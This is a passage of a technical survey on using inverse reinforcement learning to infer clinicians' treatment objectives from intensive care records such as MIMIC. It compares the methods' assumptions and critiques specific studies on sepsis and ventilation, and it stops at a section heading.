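# Inferring treatment objectives from clinicians' recorded decisions

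## What does it mean to infer a treatment objective from medical records?

In machine learning research, inferring treatment objectives from medical records means working out what clinicians were aiming for from the decisions they made. A treatment objective is what a clinician is trying to achieve or avoid for a patient, including how much of one benefit the clinician would give up for another. Analysts have to infer it because, as *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) points out, records usually don't state it explicitly. They work from electronic health records, which store data on each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and notes. Most of the work concerns intensive care, where staff measure patients constantly and adjust drugs by the hour.

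### One decision at the bedside

An intensive care doctor is treating a patient with septic shock, which is sepsis with low blood pressure. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's *International Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock 2026* (2026) define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, and report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The doctor watches the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, which depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the arteries resist the flow. Intensive care units most commonly define hypotension, or low blood pressure, as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), according to *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness* (MacKay, Piper and Docherty, 2026). *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*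 (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) explains that critically low pressure in septic shock deprives tissue of blood and can lead to irreversible organ injury and death.

The doctor can give fluid into a vein, so the heart has more to pump, or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. But too much fluid overloads the circulation, and vasopressors can injure the heart muscle and deprive other tissue of blood.

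The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving such a patient at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if the hypotension persists. It recommends norepinephrine as the first drug and an initial blood pressure target of 65 mm Hg rather than a higher one, with 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. If the organs still aren't getting enough blood after the first fluid, it allows either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more, depending on the patient and the hospital. Two careful doctors can therefore follow the guideline and still treat the same patient differently, so it is worth asking what each is trying to achieve.

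MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, contains thousands of such decisions. Version III covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) lists its contents as roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluid balance, free-text notes and dates of death. It reports a mean of 4,579 charted observations per hospital admission. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version IV, which runs from 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 stays of 65,366 people. The clinical notes for version IV are in a separate, linkable dataset, so an analyst who downloads only the main tables won't have them.

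### The same decision in notation

Most studies describe a patient's stay as a sequence of time steps. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez divided the stays in MIMIC-III into half-hour steps. The state *s* is the summary of the patient's condition that a model receives at one step. In this study, it includes readings such as mean blood pressure, heart rate, lactate and urine output. The action *a* is the treatment given during that step. The study used five dose levels each for vasopressor and fluid, which makes 25 possible actions. A policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each treatment in each state. After each action, the patient moves to a new state, with probabilities assumed to depend only on the current state and the action.

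A reward function *R*(*s*,*a*) expresses an objective mathematically by scoring states and treatments. For the septic patient, it might add 1 point for every half hour with pressure at or above 65 and subtract 0.2 for each step the vasopressor dose is above the lowest of five levels. Over a single half hour, the penalty for the highest dose is then 0.8 points, so that dose is worth giving if no lower dose will hold the pressure. If the penalty per step is 0.3 instead, the total is 1.2 points, which exceeds the point gained for holding the pressure. Both formulas reward adequate pressure, but they prescribe different treatment.

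Of course a dose given now also affects the hours that follow. An optimal policy is one that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ *R*(*s*₀,*a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁,*a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂,*a*₂) + … ], with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1

Here E is the average over the courses the illness might take, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. With half-hour steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one day ahead counts for 62% of its full value; with γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 1%. A doctor who seems indifferent to tomorrow's kidney function under one value of γ may therefore seem prudent under another.

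### Copying, inferring and improving

Researchers do three different things with these ingredients, and readers easily take one for another.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the clinician's action from the patient's recorded state. It needs only pairs of states and actions, without rewards or outcomes. It assumes that the recorded state contains the information the clinicians reacted to. Using the model's predictions as advice also assumes that the clinicians were worth copying, since the model reproduces their habits and mistakes along with their skill.

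Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that makes the recorded decisions optimal or nearly optimal. It therefore assumes that clinicians were pursuing a stable objective and pursuing it well. It also needs a model of how treatments change patients, because a choice reveals an aim only if one knows what the chooser expected to happen. Even then, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the founding paper by Ng and Russell, treats this as the central difficulty. Adding 1 to every reward changes no decision, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose one reward function, an analyst has to add a further preference, such as for simple rewards or for rewards that a clinician can interpret.

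Offline reinforcement learning starts from a stated reward and learns, from past records alone, a policy that maximises it. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) did this for fluid and vasopressor doses in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. The clinicians need not have been near-optimal, since the purpose is to do better than they did. But the reward has to be right, because the learned policy depends heavily on it. The record must also contain enough patients who received the treatments the new policy prefers, and the analyst must be able to separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) says medicine is confined to this form of learning because trying out treatments on patients would be unsafe, and adds that the method must not assign values to actions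 absent from the data.

Part of the confusion comes from studies that chain these tasks. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a cloned policy as the starting point for IRL and suggested that the inferred reward could later be used for policy optimisation. But optimising for that reward can improve on clinicians' practice only where their decisions fall short of it. The analyst must therefore assume that clinicians' decisions are good enough to reveal the objective but can still be improved when judged by it. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) explicitly relies on both assumptions, inferring a consensus reward from what most clinicians do and then flagging individual decisions that depart from it. This is coherent as long as errors are scattered, but if most clinicians share an error, the method would include it in the inferred objective.

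### Why not just ask the doctors?

People leave things out when they describe their goals. An intensive care doctor asked about hypotension may say that the vasopressor is there to raise blood pressure. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez observe that this answer omits the wish to keep the dose low, because the drug has its own dangers, and the obvious point that better blood pressure is useless if the patient does not survive the stay. A colleague would fill in these gaps without noticing, but an algorithm that maximises only the stated goal could drive up the dose to raise the pressure.

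The Edinburgh study by MacKay and colleagues gives a small example of how far practice can differ from what clinicians say. Twelve of 18 consultants gave 65 mm Hg as their standard blood pressure target, and 16 agreed that patients with chronic high blood pressure may need more. Yet of the 24 patients with that condition whose charts the team examined, 17 had a target of 65 on admission and only four had a higher one. The 42 patients on vasopressors averaged 77.6 mm Hg, although 34 of them had a target of 65. Perhaps staff wanted a margin of safety, or were slow to reduce the drug, or many of the patients had recovered enough to exceed the target. The sample is small and comes from one unit, but it shows why an analyst might want to study decisions as well as interviews, and why those decisions still need interpretation.

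The other main reason to infer an objective is that it may transfer to new settings. A rule such as "start this drug at this dose when the pressure falls below 60" is of little use in a hospital that stocks a different drug, but the aim behind it might still apply. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

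The non-uniqueness described above is probably the weak point, because the argument for transfer holds only for the right reward.

Two formulas can predict prescriptions equally well in one hospital but favour different treatments in another. Suppose one formula rewards blood pressure above 65, and another rewards giving a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is below 65. Both could produce the same prescriptions in Boston. In a hospital with a safer way to raise blood pressure, the first formula would favour the new treatment, while the second would still favour the vasopressor.

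### The diabetes study of 2013

In an early attempt, *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (2013), Asoh, Shiro and colleagues used outpatient records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Their earlier work had taken the reward from a doctor's opinion, which they could not validate, so they tried to infer it instead. The data contained 801 sequences of roughly monthly visits, 32,198 visits in all. The state was a single blood measure, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months. They divided it into normal, medium and severe at values of 6.0 and 8.0. The actions were the 38 combinations of drug groups that appeared in the records.

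The inferred rewards were 0.01 for the normal state, 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for severe, with a probability close to 1. Asoh and colleagues called this counter-intuitive, since one would expect the reward to favour the normal state. They proposed that many patients were already in the medium state when they arrived, and that keeping them there may have been the best doctors could do. They also acknowledged that the model might be too simple, or might ignore differences among doctors and patients. The optimal treatments under the inferred reward did not closely match what the doctors actually prescribed. The high probability therefore means only that this reward was more probable than the other candidates within a model that fitted poorly.

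The paper's own formula gives another reason for doubt. It calculates the probability of a recorded decision by dividing by a sum over all states and all treatments, whereas a model of the doctor's choice would sum only over the treatments available in the patient's present state. A reward can then score well by placing value on common states, whatever the doctors prescribed, and 65% of the observations were medium. If treatment made no difference and each visit were worth only the reward of its own state, the formula would give a log likelihood (a measure of fit, better when closer to zero) of about −146,000 for the reward favouring medium and about −161,000 for each of the others. The published figures are −143,568 for medium, −159,878 for normal and −162,928 for severe. If the program followed the printed formula, the 0.98 mostly reflects how often patients were in the medium state.

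### What the analyst cannot see

Hidden information is anything the clinician knew when deciding that is absent from the data given to the model. It may be missing from the database, or it may be in a note that the analyst never loaded. For example, a doctor in Tokyo who deliberately kept a frail patient's blood sugar above normal to avoid dangerous lows would have known about the frailty, but the model received only one blood value. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that several clinical decisions depend on factors outside their data, and that their "clinician policy" is a mixture of many people's decisions.

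A hidden confounder is unrecorded information that affects both the treatment chosen and the patient's outcome. For example, a doctor may reduce a dying patient's vasopressor because of an agreement to move the patient to comfort care, and the patient then dies. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that policies learned from records without such information may reproduce the withdrawal of treatment and give unsafe recommendations.

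Hidden information can lead IRL to the wrong objective even when it is not a confounder. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign lists the availability of monitored beds among the factors that affect how much fluid to give. If a bed shortage leads doctors to prefer fluid, and affects patients in no other way, it does not bias a comparison of treatment outcomes. But an analyst inferring objectives from the same decisions could wrongly conclude that the doctors thought fluid was better for the patient.

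Some facts are unknown to the clinician too, such as an infection that nobody has found. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calls this partial observation and distinguishes it from missing observations, which the decision-maker had and the analyst lacks. An undiscovered infection cannot have been a reason for the doctor's decisions, even though it can change the outcome.

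Factors that are unknown to the experts and missing from the dataset can still distort a model trained to imitate the experts' decisions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as their example. Pricing experts know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. The actual price also shifts with operating costs, which the experts don't know at the time and the dataset doesn't record. Because those costs also affected earlier prices, a model that predicts the next price from past prices learns the experts' intentions and the cost fluctuations together, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. In a hospital, an infusion pump that ran fast for several hours could have the same effect if the record held the delivered dose and not the ordered one.

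Information that the doctor had but the analyst lacks is the harder problem for inferring objectives. When two patients look identical in the data but receive different treatment, either one doctor chose worse or the doctors saw a difference that the record omits. Benac and colleagues describe this as a choice between trusting the data collection and trusting the doctors' expertise, and they trust the doctors. Standard IRL uses only the recorded state, so it has to treat the difference in treatment as inconsistency.

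## How do researchers extract a reward function from intensive care records?

Most IRL algorithms work by trial and error. The program guesses a reward function, computes the optimal policy for it, runs that policy, and compares the result with what the expert achieved. If the two differ, it adjusts the reward function and tries again. With a simulated robot, each trial takes only computer time. But hospitals have no accurate simulator of a critically ill patient, and the records show only what happened after the treatments clinicians gave.

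Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, explain where this causes trouble. Many algorithms assume a linear reward, *R*(*s*,*a*) = *w*·φ(*s*,*a*), where φ is a list of features of the state and treatment, and *w* gives each feature a weight. The feature expectation of a policy π is the discounted total of each feature that the policy would accumulate:

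μ(π) = E[ φ(*s*₀,*a*₀) + γφ(*s*₁,*a*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂,*a*₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is then *w*·μ(π). In the septic patient example, one feature counts half hours of adequate blood pressure and another counts dose levels above the lowest. Ignoring the discount, a policy that accumulates 40 such half hours and 30 such dose levels has μ = (40, 30). With weights of 1 and −0.2, its value is 40 − 6 = 34 points.

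μ is easy to calculate for the clinicians' own policy because it is an average over the recorded stays. For any other policy, the analyst has to estimate what would have happened to the patients under it. The methods below differ mainly in how they do this and in which reward functions they allow.

### Sampling the weights

Yu and colleagues studied when clinicians take patients off a mechanical ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they give during ventilation. Stopping ventilation too early can mean putting the breathing tube back in, while prolonged ventilation raises costs and the risk of complications. The state consisted of 13 features, estimated every ten minutes. Each of the eight actions combined ventilator on or off with one of four propofol levels.

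The team did not search among all possible rewards. It took a formula designed with clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and left seven weights open, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1:

- *C*₁ rewards a heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH within the normal range, and *C*₂ penalises a change of more than 20% between readings.
- *C*₃ rewards taking the patient off the ventilator, and *C*₄ rewards each further step off it.
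- *C*₅ penalises having the patient off the ventilator when oxygen levels or ventilator settings do not meet the criteria for removal.
- *C*₆ applies to each further step on the ventilator, and *C*₇ penalises putting the patient back on.

The details of such a formula affect what the weights mean. The text calls *C*₆ a cost, but the published formula adds it instead of subtracting it. As printed, a high *C*₆ would therefore express a wish to keep patients on the ventilator, and *C*₆ received the largest weight in the study. There is a similar difficulty with *C*₁. The formula scores each vital sign *v* as

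σ(*v* − *v*min) − σ(*v* − *v*max) + ½, with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

The score drops by a full point when heart rate moves from normal to far outside its range. If the normal range for blood pH is 7.3 to 7.5, a dangerous fall from 7.4 to 7.0 lowers the score by only about 0.002 points. Unless the program rescaled the readings first, *C*₁ hardly reflects blood acidity.

Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning, which adjusts the weights until the learned policy's feature expectations match the clinicians', but the policy never converged. They traced the failure to features that grow with the length of the stay and the number of times staff inserted or removed the breathing tube. A patient ventilated for ten days accumulates five times as many steps on the ventilator as one ventilated for two days, even if the same doctor applied the same rule to both. The length of stay also depended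 on the patient's circumstances, ward shortages and staff's personal preferences, so the totals did not distinguish expert treatment from other treatment.

They turned to Bayesian IRL, which scores each decision separately. It assumes that a clinician is more likely to choose a treatment the more it is worth in the long run:

Pr(*a*|*s*,*R*) = exp(α*Q*\*(*s*,*a*,*R*)) / Σ_b exp(α*Q*\*(*s*,*b*,*R*))

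Here *Q*\* is the expected total reward from giving treatment *a* now and treating optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available treatments *b*. The number α sets how reliably clinicians pick the better option. If one of two treatments is worth 1 point more than the other, they choose it 73% of the time when α = 1 and 95% of the time when α = 3. Multiplying these probabilities over all recorded decisions gives the likelihood of a set of weights. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior, which was uniform here, gives the posterior, which measures how plausible the weights are given the decisions.

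The published posterior leaves out the denominator as if it were constant, but the denominator depends on the weights. Without it, weights that raise the value of every treatment become more probable even if they explain none of the clinicians' choices, much as in the diabetes study of 2013. The description of the convergence plot suggests that the program did divide by the total over all treatments, so this may only be an error in the write-up.

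To explore the posterior, the program walks through a grid of possible weights, spending more time where the posterior is higher. For each set of weights it needs *Q*\*, which it estimates by fitted Q-iteration:

*Q*ₖ(*s*,*a*) ← *r* + γ max_b *Q*ₖ₋₁(*s*′,*b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the recorded step and *s*′ is the next recorded state. In each round, the program fits a set of decision trees that predict the right-hand side from the state and treatment. The estimates settled after about 40 rounds. This method needs only recorded steps, not a simulator. But the maximum is taken over all eight treatments, so the trees have to extrapolate for those that clinicians rarely gave in that state.

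The inferred weights also depend on the choice of patients. Yu and colleagues excluded admissions with less than 24 hours of ventilation and those in which the patient died, then kept the 707 in which staff used propofol. This selection makes sense for a study of weaning, but it means the weights can't reflect how clinicians treat dying patients.

Solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every set of weights is slow, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes poor scaling as the main drawback of the Bayesian approach. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Chan and van der Schaar avoided the repeated solving by approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution and training a second neural network alongside it to track the *Q* values, using only past data.

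Other researchers changed the terms of the formula instead. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) took its terms from the criteria for diagnosing sepsis, and inferred how much weight each should have in decisions about fluid and vasopressors. This gives the weights a clear medical meaning. But if clinicians cared about something outside the diagnostic criteria, the formula could not represent it, whatever the weights.

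### Estimating feature expectations from the batch

Lee and colleagues kept the comparison of feature expectations and looked for a way to calculate them without a simulator. They noticed that μ has the same structure as *Q*, except that it adds up features instead of rewards. For a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a*,

μ(*s*,*a*) = φ(*s*,*a*) + γ E[ μ(*s*′,*a*′) ]

where *a*′ is the treatment that the candidate policy would choose in the next state. A neural network, which they call a deep successor feature network, learns to satisfy this equation on recorded steps. The record supplies *s*, *a* and *s*′. The candidate policy supplies only *a*′, so nobody has to carry it out.

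The full procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate μ for the current policy.
2. Find the smallest weights *w* under which the clinicians' policy beats every earlier candidate by a margin.
3. Compute the optimal policy for those weights and return to step 1.

The margin condition is normally *w*·μ(clinicians) ≥ *w*·μ(candidate) + 1. The paper prints the 1 on the left side, presumably by mistake, since weights of zero would then satisfy the condition. The program runs for at most ten rounds. It stops earlier if the candidate's feature expectations come close enough to the clinicians', or if its accuracy at predicting held-out clinician actions changes by less than 5% between rounds.

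A serious problem arises when the candidate policy gives high doses to patients who never received them. The network must then estimate μ for combinations of patient and dose that the records do not contain, and its errors affect the next set of weights. Lee and colleagues therefore began with a policy already close to the clinicians'. They trained a behaviour cloning network to predict both the clinician's action and the patient's next state, and used its policy as the first candidate. Its inner layers also supplied the features φ. On the sepsis data, the procedure did not converge without this starting policy.

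The sepsis study used the MIMIC-III records of 17,898 patients, divided into four-hour steps. The state had 46 features, and the actions were five levels of vasopressor. Fluids and ventilation were part of the state, not actions, so the study does not cover clinicians' reasons for giving them.

Using a network's inner layers as features also makes the weights hard to interpret, because a doctor cannot tell what a large weight on the 37th unit of a hidden layer represents. Lee and colleagues instead plotted the total reward against individual vital signs. These plots show the direction of some preferences but do not give a formula that a clinician could check line by line.

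### Learning to tell clinicians from the model

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted a reward function that intensive care doctors could inspect. Doctors they interviewed tended to think in ranges, judging a blood pressure acceptable or worrying without giving weight to every millimetre of mercury. The researchers built this way of thinking into the reward.

Their method adapts adversarial IRL, in which two models compete. A policy generates treatment steps, and a discriminator tries to tell them from the clinicians' steps. If *D* is the discriminator's estimate that a step came from a clinician, the policy receives the reward

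*R* = log *D* − log(1 − *D*)

The reward is positive when a step looks like a clinician's and zero when the discriminator can't distinguish a clinician's step from the policy's. When the discriminator's output *D* is 0.9, the reward is about 2.2. The policy improves under this reward, the discriminator trains on the policy's new steps, and the cycle repeats until the policy's steps look like the clinicians'.

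To generate steps, the researchers needed to model how patients respond to treatment, and they used a nearest-neighbour model. To predict the result of a treatment, the program looks up similar recorded states in which clinicians gave that treatment and uses the state that followed one of them. If it finds too few, it widens the search or accepts a neighbouring dose. Every generated state therefore comes from a real patient's record. However, two patients with similar readings can respond very differently if they differ in something that the database omits.

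The researchers also started from a behaviour cloning policy to keep the generated stays close to the recorded ones. They trained the discriminator with a loss function from a Wasserstein GAN, a type of adversarial network that is more stable to train.

The readable part is a separate function *g*(*s*), which scores the patient's state. It uses only mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissue lacks oxygen). The network learns two boundaries that divide each variable into low, medium and high ranges. Five variables with three ranges each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and each combination has its own reward. A penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards pushes most of them towards zero, so a doctor has fewer nonzero rewards to inspect.

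A second function, the shaping term, captures the effects of changes in patients' conditions over time. In its simplest form, it adds *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*) at each step. Over a whole stay, these differences cancel except for the values at the start and the end, so the term doesn't change which policy is best. The analyst can discard it and interpret *g* alone.

*g* is readable but limited, because it scores only the patient's condition, not the treatment. It therefore cannot represent a preference for low vasopressor doses, except through harm from the drug that shows up in one of the five variables.

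The policy used much more information: 18 clinical measurements, 11 fixed characteristics of the patient, and flags showing which measurements were new. The flags are sensible because ordering a test can be a sign that a clinician was worried. But the method still assumes that the latest readings describe the patient well enough that earlier ones add nothing.

### Rewarding the outcomes that clinicians expected

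A doctor who gives a vasopressor is usually thinking about what the pressure will be in an hour. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore attached the reward to predicted outcomes:

*R*(*h*,*a*) = *w*·E[ *Y*(*a*) | *h* ]

Here *h* is the patient's recorded history, including past treatments, and *Y*(*a*) is the patient's next set of readings if treatment *a* is given. In the main example, *Y* contains the size of a tumour and the severity of side effects. The weights on both should be negative, since a doctor wants less of each. If the weight on tumour size is larger in absolute terms than the weight on side effects, the doctor is treating aggressively.

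Predicting *Y*(*a*) from records is difficult because clinicians do not choose treatments at random. For example, doctors may treat patients whose tumours have been growing for some time, and these patients may also be more likely to suffer severe side effects. In an ordinary prediction model, the treatment could then appear to cause harm that the illness would have caused anyway. Bica and colleagues used a network that represents patients' histories without revealing which treatment followed, so that patients on different treatments can be compared more fairly.

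The outcome model also removes the need to start near the clinicians' policy. Lee and colleagues took the next state from the record, whereas Bica and colleagues add the predicted outcome to the history and continue from there. They can do this for any treatment, so the first candidate can be a policy computed from random reward weights. But if the outcome model is wrong about a rare treatment, the error will be treated as a real effect.

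A linear reward has an obvious limitation in medicine. Clinicians usually want a temperature or a blood pressure in the middle of a range, whereas a linear reward always favours either higher or lower values. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, replaced it with an additive model:

*g*(*s*′) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*s*′₁) + *f*₂(*s*′₂) + …

Each *f* is a flexible curve for one variable of the predicted next state, and a clinician can inspect the curves one at a time. Adding a variable adds only one curve, so the model could use 29 time-varying measurements. With three ranges per variable, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's table would need about 69 trillion entries to cover 29 variables. However, the additive model can't learn interactions between variables, for example that low blood pressure is worse when lactate is high.

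To correct for non-random treatment, Chang and colleagues used inverse propensity weights. When training the outcome model, they gave each recorded step the weight

*P*(*a*) / π_E(*a*|*h*)

where *P*(*a*) is how often clinicians gave the treatment overall and π_E(*a*|*h*) is the estimated probability of giving it to a patient with this history. Suppose 10% of all steps involve a high vasopressor dose. A patient whose history made that dose 50% likely gets a weight of 0.2, and a patient for whom it was only 2% likely gets a weight of 5. Unexpected treatments count for more, because they show what happens when the usual reasons for a treatment are absent. If the probability falls to 0.1%, the weight rises to 100 and a single patient can dominate the estimate.

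The reward then goes into an adversarial algorithm like the one above. To guard against errors in the outcome model, Chang and colleagues predicted only one step ahead, used the recorded next state whenever the policy chose the same treatment as the clinician, and gave simulated steps half the weight of real ones. They also pulled the policy towards a behaviour cloning policy, reducing the pull to zero over the first half of training. Without this pull, action matching fell from 74.7% to 12.9%, so the algorithm depended heavily on imitation, as in the studies by Lee and by Srinivasan.

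Both teams explicitly assume that there are no hidden confounders and that every treatment has some chance of being given at every step. Propensity weights and balanced histories can correct only for recorded reasons for treatment. If doctors gave vasopressors to patients who looked grey and clammy, but nobody recorded their appearance, neither technique would remove the resulting bias.

Bica and colleagues remark that causal inference needs these assumptions but that they do not constrain the IRL set-up, so the algorithm will still run if they are false. But the weights describe preferences over predicted outcomes, so a wrong prediction makes the inferred preference wrong too. Even if the assumptions hold, they support only the predictions, and the weights could still reflect a bed shortage rather than a medical preference.

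### Inferring limits instead of goals

Some of what clinicians want is easier to describe as a limit than as a trade-off. A penalty on vasopressor dose implies that a large enough benefit justifies any dose, whereas a limit rules some doses out whatever the benefit. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, took the reward from earlier work and inferred the limits from the records. The eventual policy solves

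maximise E[ Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ ] ≤ κ

where *c*ₜ is the inferred cost of a step and κ is the total cost allowed. Strictly speaking, this limits the expected total and does not forbid any single dose.

To infer the cost, the underlying theory assumes that clinicians choose among permitted courses of treatment, and that courses with higher rewards are more likely:

*p*(records | limits) ∝ Π exp(*R*(τ)) × 1[τ is permitted]

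The symbol τ stands for one patient's course, and the last factor is 1 if the course stays within the limits and 0 otherwise. So if a course would earn a high reward but clinicians never choose it, a limit probably rules it out. But they may instead have avoided it because the reward formula omitted something they cared about, or because they knew something about the patient that isn't in the record.

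Fang and colleagues needed examples of forbidden treatment, which records do not label. They trained a generative model on MIMIC-III and used it to generate treatment courses with unusually high rewards, reasoning that an excessive reward can lead a policy to break limits. They then trained a transformer, a neural network that can weigh events across a patient's whole history, to assign high costs to the generated courses and low costs to the recorded ones.

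This method is ingenious, but its labels are questionable. Fang and colleagues label a generated treatment course a violation because of how the model produced it, and no clinician has judged it unsafe. They label the recorded courses safe, although by their own figures physicians gave vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 2.27% of cases, and they link doses that high to higher mortality. The cost function may therefore partly measure how artificial a course looks. However, they also show that inferred costs rise with mortality and with dangerous vital signs, which is some evidence that the function captures danger too.

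### What newer work adds

Recent methods have simplified the calculations. The base step used by Benac and colleagues learns the reward and the *Q* values together, by minimising

−Σ log π(*a*|*x*) + λ Σ ℓ( *Q*(*x*,*a*) − *r*(*x*,*a*) − γ*V*(*x*′) )

where *x* is the recorded part of the state. The first term is small when the policy gives high probability to the clinicians' actions. In the second, *V*(*x*′) is the value of the next recorded state, and ℓ penalises *Q* values that are inconsistent with the reward and what follows. The method needs no simulated stays, no discriminator and no separate reinforcement learning problem for each reward. Benac and colleagues then add a second stage to estimate how much information might be missing.

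A more fundamental result comes from van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, who list clinical decisions among the uses of their theory. They assume the same kind of choice rule as Bayesian IRL, with α set to 1 and a *Q* that allows for some randomness in later choices too. Under that rule, they describe exactly which rewards no amount of behavioural data can tell apart. If *r*† is the true reward, then so is

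*r*(*s*,*a*) = *r*†(*s*,*a*) + *c*(*s*) − γ E[ *c*(*s*′) | *s*,*a* ]

as far as the data can show, for any function *c* of the state. An analyst could let *c* favour high blood pressure, low blood pressure or a heart rate of exactly 71, and the predicted decisions would be the same.

One reward function in this family is the logarithm of the clinicians' policy, log π(*a*|*s*). Suppose clinicians start a vasopressor in 80% of steps with a certain recorded state and withhold it in 20%. The logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. Someone who chose by the softmax rule, using those numbers as rewards and ignoring later steps, would start the drug 80% of the time. So a behaviour cloning model already contains a reward function that reproduces the clinicians' behaviour, but that function doesn't explain their reasons.

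In all of the methods above, what IRL adds to behaviour cloning therefore comes from the restrictions that analysts impose, such as seven terms chosen in advance, five variables in three ranges, or a separate curve for each measurement. Those restrictions may well be sensible, and interviews with doctors can support them, but the records alone can't establish that they are right.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy gives correct differences in value between policies, even though the true reward remains unknown. This works because the terms with *c* cancel over time, provided treatments have the same effects as in the original data. To use a reward in a hospital where treatments work differently, the analyst needs to choose one reward from the family, for example by setting the reward for giving no vasopressor to zero in every state. That is a substantive medical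 assumption, since withholding the drug is not equally acceptable for every patient. The paper also provides valid confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods have generally lacked.

Their account of the choice rule also offers a way to interpret the apparent randomness in decisions as the effect of factors that the decision-maker saw but the analyst did not. This interpretation requires the factors to be independent across treatments and time steps. A moment's distraction might meet that condition, but frailty or an agreement to limit treatment would not, because either would affect a patient's care for days.

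Another approach uses evidence other than the treatments themselves. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a reward for sepsis treatment learned from preferences in clinical narratives. Comparing whole courses of treatment lets an analyst learn from imperfect decisions without treating each one as an example to follow. Many different rewards are consistent with the same treatment decisions, so adding this evidence seems more promising than improving the algorithm, although it depends on what staff chose to write down.

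### Assumptions compared

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) points out that medical IRL needs skilled clinicians with a coherent objective and records that cover enough of their decisions.

| Method | State | Effects of treatment | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL (Yu and colleagues) | 13 current features are enough | Recorded steps are enough to estimate the value of every treatment | Better treatments are more likely, under a reward with seven preset terms |
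| Deep successor features (Lee and colleagues) | 46 current features are enough | Recorded steps are enough if candidate policies stay close to the clinicians' | Optimal for a linear reward on learned features |
| Readable adversarial IRL (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez) | The latest readings are enough | Patients with similar readings respond similarly to the same treatment | Near-optimal for a reward based on five variables |
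| Counterfactual IRL (Bica and colleagues) | The recorded history is enough | No hidden confounders, and every treatment is possible at every step | Aimed at a linear reward on predicted outcomes, not always successfully |
| Additive counterfactual IRL (Chang and colleagues) | The recorded history is enough to predict outcomes | No hidden confounders, and every treatment is possible at every step | Near-optimal for a sum of separate curves |
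| Inverse constrained learning (Fang and colleagues) | The recorded history is enough | A generative model can produce realistic courses of treatment | Within unstated limits, under a reward known in advance |
| Joint learning of reward and *Q* (Benac and colleagues, base step) | Recorded observations are enough; the second stage drops this assumption | Recorded steps are enough | Near-optimal, with better treatments more likely |
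| Softmax theory (van der Laan and colleagues) | The current state is enough, apart from independent random factors | Stable over time, and every treatment is possible in every state | Follow the softmax rule exactly, with a known discount factor |

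## What objectives did the studies report, and what does agreement with clinicians prove?

Researchers have mostly inferred objectives that seem medically sensible, such as keeping vital signs stable or raising low blood pressure. The usual evidence for these objectives is action matching, the share of recorded decisions that match the action the model ranks highest. But very different objectives can produce nearly the same score, and a model can score well by predicting decisions that required no thought.

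### Ventilation: different weights, same score

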